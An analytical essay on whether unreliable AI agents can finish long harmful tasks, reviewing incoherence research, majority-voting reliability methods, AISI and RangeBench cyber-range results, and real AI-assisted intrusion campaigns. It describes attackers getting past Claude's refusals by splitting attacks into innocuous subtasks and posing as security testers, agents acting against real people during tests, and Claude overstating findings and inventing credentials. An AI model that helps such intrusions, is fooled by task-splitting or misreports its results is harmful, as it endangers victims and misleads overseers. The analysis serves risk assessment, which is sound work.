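Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues focused on variance as a share of total error. This share is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but their average is correct. An ICLR abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the share "incoherence". The team later changed the term to "error-incoherence", after readers had taken the original to mean muddled behaviour in general.

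The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models in the summer of 2025, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing software bugs, and answering questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals.

Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding was that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty could have explained this result. They therefore compared the longer half of the attempts at each question with the shorter half. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

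The findings on model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, the team trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Bias and variance both fell as these models got larger, but bias fell faster, which suggests that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The team also reported an earlier survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, humans, organisations and AI models to be less coherent. In a summary published in February 2026, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

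They also tested whether averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question would help. Averaging reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. They point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts.

Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that AI systems will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to consistently pursue a goal that nobody trained them to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by reading French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down.

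The forecast partly supports the argument from unreliability and partly weakens it. A system whose behaviour becomes more erratic as a task goes on is badly suited to a secret campaign lasting months. But a meltdown is a disaster whether or not anyone intended it, and repeated attempts can overcome random errors, at least where failed attempts have little consequence and success is easy to recognise.

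However, the share of a model's error that comes from variance does not directly measure whether another attempt will help. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, its variance share under squared error is exactly *p*. A model that is right one time in ten therefore has 90 per cent of its error as bias, yet it does very well if it can check its answers and try again. A model whose answers scatter widely among wrong options has a high variance share, but more attempts will not help it.

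### Objections to the forecast

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the share of a model's error that comes from variance doesn't show how large the error is. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, but it hardly ever makes an error and could pursue a harmful goal very effectively.

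In the comments below the post, members of the research team agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems and said they had revised their summary, but they defended the main idea. One of them argued that AI companies work hard to reduce errors overall but not to change the mix of bias and variance, so the mix still indicates what the remaining failures will look like. If those failures are mostly due to variance, a model that pursues an unwanted goal is less likely to pursue the same goal at another time, and other copies of it are less likely to pursue that goal too.

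That reply is reasonable for failures like those in the tests. RobertM answered that a deceptive system would look "incoherent" but friendly while people were measuring it. The experiments do not address this possibility, because they all measure error against a known target on tasks where the models had no evident reason to deceive. Another commenter noted that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy, as in poker, and that the measure would count even skilful play of this kind as incoherent.

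*Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that the questions themselves may explain why answers vary more after longer reasoning. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to support more answers than a short one can, so longer attempts would vary more whichever model was answering. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question does not rule this out, so the correlation is well supported but its cause is still open.

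A third post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that "incoherence" covers three different problems. An agent may lose track of something it read early in a long task, fail to look for a danger that one question would have revealed, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post predicts that the first problem accounts for most of the measured incoherence. It proposes testing this by repeating the forgotten information just before the decision and seeing whether the agent behaves differently, but does not report running the test.

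If the distinction is right, restarting with its memory cleared may well fix an agent that has lost track, but an agent that never thinks to look for a danger will probably overlook it on every attempt. The same post argues that incoherent failure is the more pressing risk now because people are rushing to connect confused agents to important systems. It also notes that standard coding tests allow retries and rarely include tasks in which a single careless action would be disastrous. Good results on them may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it gets only one chance.

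### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Engineers faced the problem of accumulating errors long before language models existed. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could give dependable results when every part of it sometimes fails.

His simplest method is to build three copies of a network and take a majority vote of their outputs. The component that counts the votes can fail too, with probability *ε*. If each copy is wrong with probability *η*, and the copies fail independently, the result is wrong with probability

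*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

A result decided by vote can never be more reliable than the component that counts the final vote. If each copy is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the vote counter fails 1 per cent of the time, the result is wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. An agent that relies on a check is limited in the same way. If the check wrongly passes one failure in ten, the agent will sometimes move on from a step that did not work.

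Voting again at each stage can stop errors from building up through a long calculation, but only if *ε* is below 1/6. Above that, the errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss. The limit of 1/6 applies to the most favourable arrangement. Von Neumann could prove that his construction would work for any network only if its components failed less than 0.73 per cent of the time. Each extra stage in the longest chain also roughly tripled the number of components, which he called impractical.

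He therefore proposed a second method, called multiplexing, in which each signal travels along a bundle of wires instead of one. The signal counts as "on" if nearly all the wires are on. After each operation, further components compare wires from the bundle and correct those that differ from the majority. If the components are reliable enough, adding wires can make the chance of a malfunction as small as one likes.

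Both methods need errors to be independent. If one cause can make all three copies fail together, the vote gives no protection. Von Neumann had to shuffle the wires in each bundle so that wires carrying the same error would not end up in the same vote. Copies of an AI model share their training, so they may share many of their mistakes.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the same idea to a language model solving the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that tried to write out the whole solution began to fail beyond five or six disks. Even with an error rate of one in a thousand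 moves, the chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle without a mistake would be about 1 in 10^456.

Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call includes only the strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the position that will result. The system repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability

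1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, and the chance of a perfect run is 99.9 per cent. With *p* = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives only a 34 per cent chance of a perfect run, but a lead of four gives 99 per cent. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger lead. Meyerson and colleagues used *k* = 3, and the system solved the puzzle without error.

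Splitting the task into single moves was essential. If each call had to produce *m* moves, its answer would be correct only if every move was correct, and the expected computation needed to get enough correct votes would grow exponentially with *m*.

Repeated errors were the main threat here too. The model was usually wrong on about one move in a thousand, but about one in ten of its answers longer than roughly 700 tokens was wrong. The system therefore discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, on the theory that these were signs of confusion. Before this change, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than independent errors would produce, and discarding those answers reduced the number. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

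The experiment refutes the claim that a system with a persistent error rate cannot complete a very long series of correct steps. However, the conditions were very favourable. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and the right move was nearly always the model's most likely answer. The puzzle has no hidden information and no opponent, and every move has exactly one result.

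MAKER also did not work by trial and error. It never observed any actual pegs, and each call relied on the position that the previous call had predicted. It succeeded because the model could predict the effect of one move almost perfectly, and voting removed the few mistakes. An agent in an unfamiliar setting might predict badly at every step, and voting would then only confirm its errors.

### Harmful tasks that an agent could split and check

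An agent can use these methods to do harm only if it or someone else can first divide the task into suitable steps. Meyerson and colleagues call this "insight", as opposed to "execution", and leave it largely to future research. In early experiments, they had models vote on how to divide the multiplication of large numbers into steps, with promising results. But multiplication has a known structure, unlike a plan to cause a catastrophe. If the plan is wrong, the agent can carry out every step correctly and still fail.

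Some kinds of attack offer few chances to check progress. If a plan depends on how millions of people or several governments will respond, no small test will reliably show whether it will work. A physical process that takes months and reveals a mistake only at the end is like the safe without clicks. The sceptics' multiplication comes closest to being right in these cases.

An agent can't retry an irreversible action, but before acting it could poll a hundred copies of itself and go with the majority. This would remove much of the random error from its decision, but not an error that all the copies share, such as a wrong prediction of what the action will do.

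Breaking into a computer network is much better suited to persistence. The work divides into steps, such as finding a machine, gaining access to it and looking for passwords, and the attacker can quickly tell whether most of them have worked. If the attacker practises on a copy of the target software first, only the attempts on the real network risk getting the attacker stopped. Researchers can run agents on simulated networks to measure how often they complete all the steps.

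## How do persistence and information affect success in simulated cyberattacks?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, runs agents on cyber ranges to measure how well the agents can break into networks. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can repeat the same attack many times without harming anyone.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range to date, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models gained control of the company's research systems in every run they completed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate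 were below 78 per cent, it would have less than a one in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

The builders of earlier ranges had planted a weak route for the models to find. Zero Energy had no such route, and the models received only a goal. According to the technical report quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the agents "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. The result is strong evidence that unfamiliar surroundings do not defeat these models. It does not show that an agent can succeed with a poor world model, because the agents used their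 experiments to learn how the relevant parts of the network worked.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to reach the same goal. Both models almost always succeeded when they could work for that long, so the older model seems to have made up for lesser skill with persistence.

The conditions favoured the models in some ways. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models still had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The next version of the range will separately test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold.

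### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In April 2026, the best result was much less reliable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that starts with surveying a company's network and ends with taking it over completely. The network has about 20 machines and no active defenders. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On average, it completed 22 of the 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

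By the sceptics' multiplication, an agent that finishes all 32 steps 30 per cent of the time must complete each step about 96.3 per cent of the time. Each step is a milestone, and an agent can make many failed attempts before it reaches one, so the 96.3 per cent is its reliability after it has corrected its mistakes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. This corresponds to a 98.4 per cent chance of success at each step, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would be enough to double the overall success rate. The later version also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment, and no model had solved it before. The earlier version failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office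 part of the network, so its failure was little evidence of how well it could handle industrial systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of reliability. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from 7 to 65 per cent, and six in ten with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent. The results on The Last Ones alone therefore cannot establish that the later version was better, although its success on Cooling Tower also suggests that it was.

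### What a longer run buys

AISI allowed each run on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. In a separate study, AISI and the security company Irregular tested models with much higher token limits than evaluators usually set. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that extra tokens rarely changed results until recently, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from failures. Models released in November 2025 made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. They solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

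Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, each adding about 5 points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens, so persistence helps, but on hard tasks the number of tokens needed grows quickly.

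An attacker could instead spend the 50 million tokens on 25 separate runs of 2 million. If each run had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 72 per cent of the time, far more often than the single long run. But the gain would shrink if the model kept failing at the same tasks.

Irregular has proposed a measure that helps with this choice: cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when runs are very short, because almost none succeed, and it falls as the budget for each run grows. Beyond some point it rises again, because the extra tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal error or followed a dead end. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their difficult tasks. An attacker who knew which budget gave the lowest cost per success could abandon unpromising runs at that point and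 start again.

A larger token budget gives an agent more attempts, so it partly measures persistence, but it also gives the agent more time to learn about its target. An agent that has worked on a network for hours may know which machines exist and which approaches have failed, and it may still have access to a machine it broke into earlier. AISI gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work so they could keep track of more of it. Without such a record, an agent might use its extra tokens to repeat the same mistakes.

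An agent can even benefit from another agent's persistence without having to repeat it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes a model that saved time and money by using what a different model had already achieved against a target.

Better models have also reduced the need for long runs. On a set of narrower tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens each, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Under the same limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI estimated would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six, and its failures on the sixth were due to the token limit, since it solved that task every time once AISI removed the limit.

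### RangeBench varies what the agent knows

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how much an attacker needs to know. Its benchmark, RangeBench, contains 1,148 cyber ranges, and the same models attacked each range with different amounts of information about it.

In every range, the agent has to break into three machines in order, and it can reach each one only from the one before. Each machine contains a hidden objective that lets the testers verify how far the agent got. The collection contains 287 attack chains, each set in four networks of different sizes, from about 7 to about 50 visible machines. All the weaknesses are real and were already public. Jiang and colleagues kept a range only if an agent with detailed instructions had completed the attack, so every range can be completed.

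The agents in the main test received one of three levels of information:

- L0 gives the address of the entry point and the final objective.
- L1 adds a map of the network.
- L2 adds the services running on the target machines, the known vulnerability that each target has, and any login credentials the attack requires.

No level of information includes instructions or code for exploiting a vulnerability. Each model attempted each range once at each level, with a limit of 300 turns or one hour per attempt.

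| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The map added only 2 to 5 percentage points, while the further details in L2 added 17 to 36. Because the four versions of each chain are closely related, Jiang and colleagues base their margins of error on the 287 chains. Their most cautious margin for a difference between two conditions is 16 points. The gain from L2 exceeds this for all four models, but the gain from the map does not, although it is positive for all four. The map may have added little because an agent can discover a network's layout fairly easily by exploring, whereas finding out which machine has which weakness takes much of the effort.

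With L0, Kimi-K3 succeeds 15.4 per cent of the time. If every range were equally hard and attempts were independent, the retry formula would give it a 57 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts, about the same as in one attempt with L2. The ranges surely differ in difficulty, so matching L2 would probably take more than five attempts. Jiang and colleagues did not measure this number, but the estimate suggests that persistence can replace a good deal of information when failure has no consequences.

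The experiment does not isolate the effect of a more accurate world model. Part of L2 is a description of the network, which should improve the agent's predictions. But login credentials provide access more than knowledge, and they spare the agent the work of finding them. The name of a known vulnerability may also help a model recall something from its training data. Even with L0, the agents had extensive general knowledge of computers. RangeBench therefore tests how much an attacker gains from knowing about one particular network, and does not show how an agent with a poor understanding of computers would do.

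An agent with that general knowledge but almost no information about its target still completed the attack about one time in seven, in an hour or less. Accurate information in advance greatly improved its chances but was not required.

### Agents that got in but did not finish

Errors built up over the three machines. With L2, Kimi-K3 broke into the first machine in 73.8 per cent of runs, the first two in 64.2 per cent and all three in 55.7 per cent. After each break-in, its chance of breaking into the next machine was about 87 per cent. If that rate held for a chain of ten machines, Kimi-K3 would break into all ten in 21 per cent of runs.

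For each of the four models, between 24.5 and 47.0 per cent of the runs that got into the first machine failed to finish. This is the strongest evidence in the range results that long attacks are hard to complete. Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the later weaknesses were harder to exploit or the agents lost track of what they were doing as the task went on. Finding out would require runs that start from a later machine.

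Some agents may have run out of time. In the largest networks, Kimi-K3's median run lasted 56.7 minutes, close to the one-hour limit, although this includes delays outside the agent's control. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15 hours, so a one-hour limit gives agents little time to persist.

Increasing the network from about 7 visible machines to about 50 reduced the success rate by 10 or 11 percentage points and raised the median number of actions by 51 to 74 per cent. The extra machines were irrelevant to the attack, but the agents had to explore them to find that out. The agents made up for much of the information they lacked by taking more actions, at least until the hour ended.

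Models that took more actions did not always succeed more often. GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest success rate and stopped soonest, after a median of 86 actions compared with Kimi-K3's 138. It may have stopped because it had nothing left to try or because it refused to continue, since the testers counted refusals as failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took the most actions, 152, but had a much lower success rate than Kimi-K3.

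A smaller experiment in the same study more directly compares persistence with and without feedback. While building the ranges, Jiang and colleagues had an agent attack each candidate with full instructions, to confirm that the attack was possible. In one sample, they attributed 77 failures to the agent's own mistakes. With another 100 turns, the agent succeeded in 14 of these attacks. With the same extra turns and a diagnosis of what had gone wrong, it succeeded in 31. A real attacker would rarely get such good advice, because the system that diagnosed the failures could inspect the simulated network as well as the record of the attack.

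### What the ranges leave out

The most important omission from The Last Ones is defenders, and the range doesn't penalize an agent for setting off alarms. An agent that sets off alarms with a hundred mistakes before finding the right step gets the same score as one that finds it immediately. The range therefore shows how much an agent can achieve through persistence when no one stops it after a failed attempt.

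Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, so the result cannot show whether the Astra models could have stayed hidden or kept their access. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users. This gave the models fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that avoiding detection is harder for current models than breaking in. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts at individual challenges in simulated network attacks, up from 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In challenges that tested evasion, it scored 52 per cent, compared with 51 for the older model. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The results on Zero Energy do not necessarily contradict this, because that range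 had no human response and its setup gave the models a head start.

RAND argues that evaluations should include active defenders, and AISI has said that it will build ranges with monitoring and real-time response. More realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people, and had resumed most testing by October. The models that attacked Zero Energy had no internet access.

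RangeBench in particular is limited by its use of known vulnerabilities. An agent that recognises a published weakness may be recalling an attack rather than working one out, and a company that installs updates promptly would have removed many of these weaknesses. This is less of a problem for Zero Energy, because the Astra models had to find routes that nobody had prepared for them, although its software lacked the updates released from September 2026 onwards.

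Failed runs are cheap compared with human labour. An expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, a model that succeeded in three runs out of ten would cost about $283 per success, including the failed runs.

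The same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. But DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 only up to step 11, then stalled. All 70 runs may therefore stall at the same step.

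## How have real attackers used AI models that make mistakes?

Real attackers can make up for a model's mistakes in ways that cyber ranges do not test. They can have people check the model's work, as a group of spies did in 2025, and they can leave a difficult target for an easier one, as a thief or small gang did in early 2026.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" but gave no exact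 number. If a handful means about five, the group broke into about one in six of its targets.

The human operators chose the targets. Their software divided each attack into small tasks, such as surveying a network or testing a password, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, but dividing the attacks made each task look legitimate on its own, and the operators pretended to work for security companies that were testing defences. The division also kept the tasks short and allowed checks between them.

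Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's shorter account, people intervened at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking campaign. They decided, for example, whether to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into it, and which data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

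### Mistakes that are cheap to catch

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A false password is easy to catch because it fails as soon as anyone tries it. If Claude reports 100 passwords and only 20 work, a program can try all 100 in a few minutes and keep those 20. Claude could also do this itself, and in this campaign it tested stolen credentials across the victims' systems. The main risk for the attacker is that the victim's security staff might notice the 80 failed logins.

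A false intelligence finding produces no error message, so someone who knows the subject has to judge whether a document is really secret and whether it matters. If Claude reports 100 findings and 20 are valuable, an analyst who spends half an hour on each will need 50 hours to check them all, and still won't learn what Claude overlooked. This is a serious problem for spies, because they are trying to steal information. A criminal who steals card numbers can detect errors more easily, because a bad number fails at the first payment.

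### What outside researchers dispute

Many security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some called it "made up". Murray's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) describes more measured critics as underwhelmed. They said AI's actual role in the attacks was unclear.

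Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who asked why models would give attackers what they want 90 per cent of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". Ars Technica added that Anthropic had not described the specific techniques, and asked what good the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, since human hackers using traditional methods might have broken into more of the targets.

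Anthropic's 90 per cent figure is the share of the work that Claude did, including work that failed, but Tentler treats it as a success rate. The figure is hard to verify because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and outsiders do not have those records. There is less disagreement about novelty than it seems, because Anthropic also says that the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. Nobody knows how a team of human hackers would have done against the same 30 organisations. An attacker can accept a low success rate if each failure takes only a few minutes of an operator's time.

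### The FortiGate campaign

FortiGate firewalls control the traffic entering and leaving an organisation's network. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon believes the attacker was one person or a small group, wanted money, and had low-to-medium technical skill.

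The attacker used at least two commercial AI models to plan attacks and write software. To break in, the attacker looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, which didn't require a software flaw. Many of the firewalls had no second login check.

The attacker mostly failed when trying anything beyond this simple method. The AI-written tools worked in ordinary conditions but broke in unusual ones. The models produced technically accurate commands, but the attacker could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan. The attacker's own notes record repeated failures against victims who had installed security updates or closed the connections the attack needed. Amazon writes that when the attacker met strong defences, they "simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting". The campaign as a whole was persistent even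 though the attacker gave up quickly on individual victims.

Some of the break-ins were still serious. In several organisations, the attacker copied complete databases of login credentials and targeted the backup systems, which Amazon sees as possible preparation for ransomware (software that locks an organisation's data until it pays). Amazon does not say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown. The 600 devices belonged to fewer than 600 organisations because some victims owned several.

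### Any victim or a chosen one

These cases suggest that the accuracy an attacker needs depends on whether they need a particular victim. The FortiGate attacker did not appear to target particular countries or industries. TechCentral.ie's *AI helps novice threat actor compromise FortiGate devices in dozens of countries* reports that the victims' only apparent common feature was a FortiGate firewall that anyone could reach over the internet.

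Suppose an attacker can guess the password of one firewall in 200. The attacker has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting into any particular firewall, and repeating the same guesses won't improve it. Trying 200 different firewalls gives the attacker a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one, and an attacker who tries 120,000 can expect to get into about 600.

Differences in difficulty limit the value of repeated attempts at one task, but they don't hurt an attacker who tries many targets. The expected number of victims is the number of targets times the average success rate, however much the rate varies between targets. Being stopped also matters less, because a target that shuts the attacker out doesn't protect the next one.

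An attacker who will accept any victim therefore needs only to know one common weakness and recognise success. An attacker who must break into a particular defended network has to deal with whatever is unusual about it, and can't switch to another target after failing. On cyber ranges, too, agents did far better when they knew the weaknesses of the network they were attacking. GTG-1002 was between these two cases, because it chose its 30 targets but could benefit even if it broke into only a few.

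### Later campaigns against any victim

Later in 2026, criminals used much more autonomous systems in the same way. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks and succeeded at more than 100, or about 8 per cent. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who discovered the campaign, estimated that it had used about $5,000 worth of AI tokens. That is about $4 per site attempted and $50 per success.

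According to Fagerland's own report, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), the system's agents posted each fact they discovered to a shared record, which all of them could use to decide what to try next. Many of the approaches they tried failed. The hacker's task list was a set of working online shops in four countries, which another automated process had apparently gathered.

The agents were more capable than the FortiGate attacker. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for other systems connected to the company, found a control panel, and broke in through a subtle flaw after hours of trial and error. An attacker who will accept any victim doesn't need this kind of skill. The agents' behavior makes Anthropic's 2025 claims about autonomy more plausible but cannot confirm them.

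The number of break-ins probably overstates the harm. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had no sign that the intruder reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Reuters, in a report carried by Claims Journal, could not establish how much data the hacker took. The evidence is also biased towards careless attackers. Amazon and NorForge both learned so much because the attackers had left their own systems open to the internet.

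Other criminals had similar results on a smaller scale:

- An attacker who gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex mostly vague instructions broke into 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*.
- Russian-speaking extortionists used the AI tool Cursor against seven companies. Many commands failed until the hackers refined their instructions, as eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* explains. A researcher at Gambit Security, the firm that found the case, thought AI had made them 30 to 50 per cent faster.
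- Gambit also documented an agent-driven campaign that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

In April 2026, Google had not yet widely seen mass attacks run entirely by AI agents (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*). By November, its analysts believed they had found the first attack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system compared versions of widely used programs from before and after a repair, worked out what the flaw had been, and attacked sites that had not yet installed the repair. It was fast but left obvious traces. Investigators recovered data pointing to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

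Otto also reports that hundreds of supposed attack programs for two flaws in the programming language PHP appeared within days after its makers repaired the flaws on 21 October. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. An attacker can test such programs on a private copy of the software and discard the ones that fail.

### Later campaigns against chosen targets

Two cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) bear on attackers who want something specific, and they point in different directions.

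The first is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and considers consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a known group. It planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operators copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. In a separate operation, they took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. They reached some people through companies that run hotel Wi-Fi.

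GTG-20006 shows that attackers can use fallible models against selected and defended targets. But its operators were much more skilled than the FortiGate attacker, and they used AI agents to monitor what mattered most to them, whether security products detected their malicious software. When a product did, the agents changed the software and tested it again until none detected it. The operators also had some choice of victim, since one drone manufacturer could substitute for another.

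GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal operation, wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. After tricking one AI company's automated testing system into handing over credentials, it repeated the method with small changes against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It succeeded in stealing credentials of a kind that many companies hold, but it tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model and all of them failed. Anthropic is reporting on the security of its own model here, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

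These operations differed in skill, money and the strength of their targets' defences, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in their results came from the accuracy of the models. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how they organise the models' work rather than for their technical skill. That fits GTG-20006, whose operators mainly stepped in to refine the automated process.

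### Can many small breaches add up to a catastrophe?

None of these campaigns was a catastrophe, and adding more of them would be a slow way to cause one. At $50 per break-in, $1 million would pay for 20,000 break-ins, and each would have to do $50,000 of damage to reach a total of $1 billion. The price would probably rise as the easiest victims ran out. Separate thefts would not meet the threshold in the California law, which applies to damage from a single incident, and stealing more card numbers would not cause mass death.

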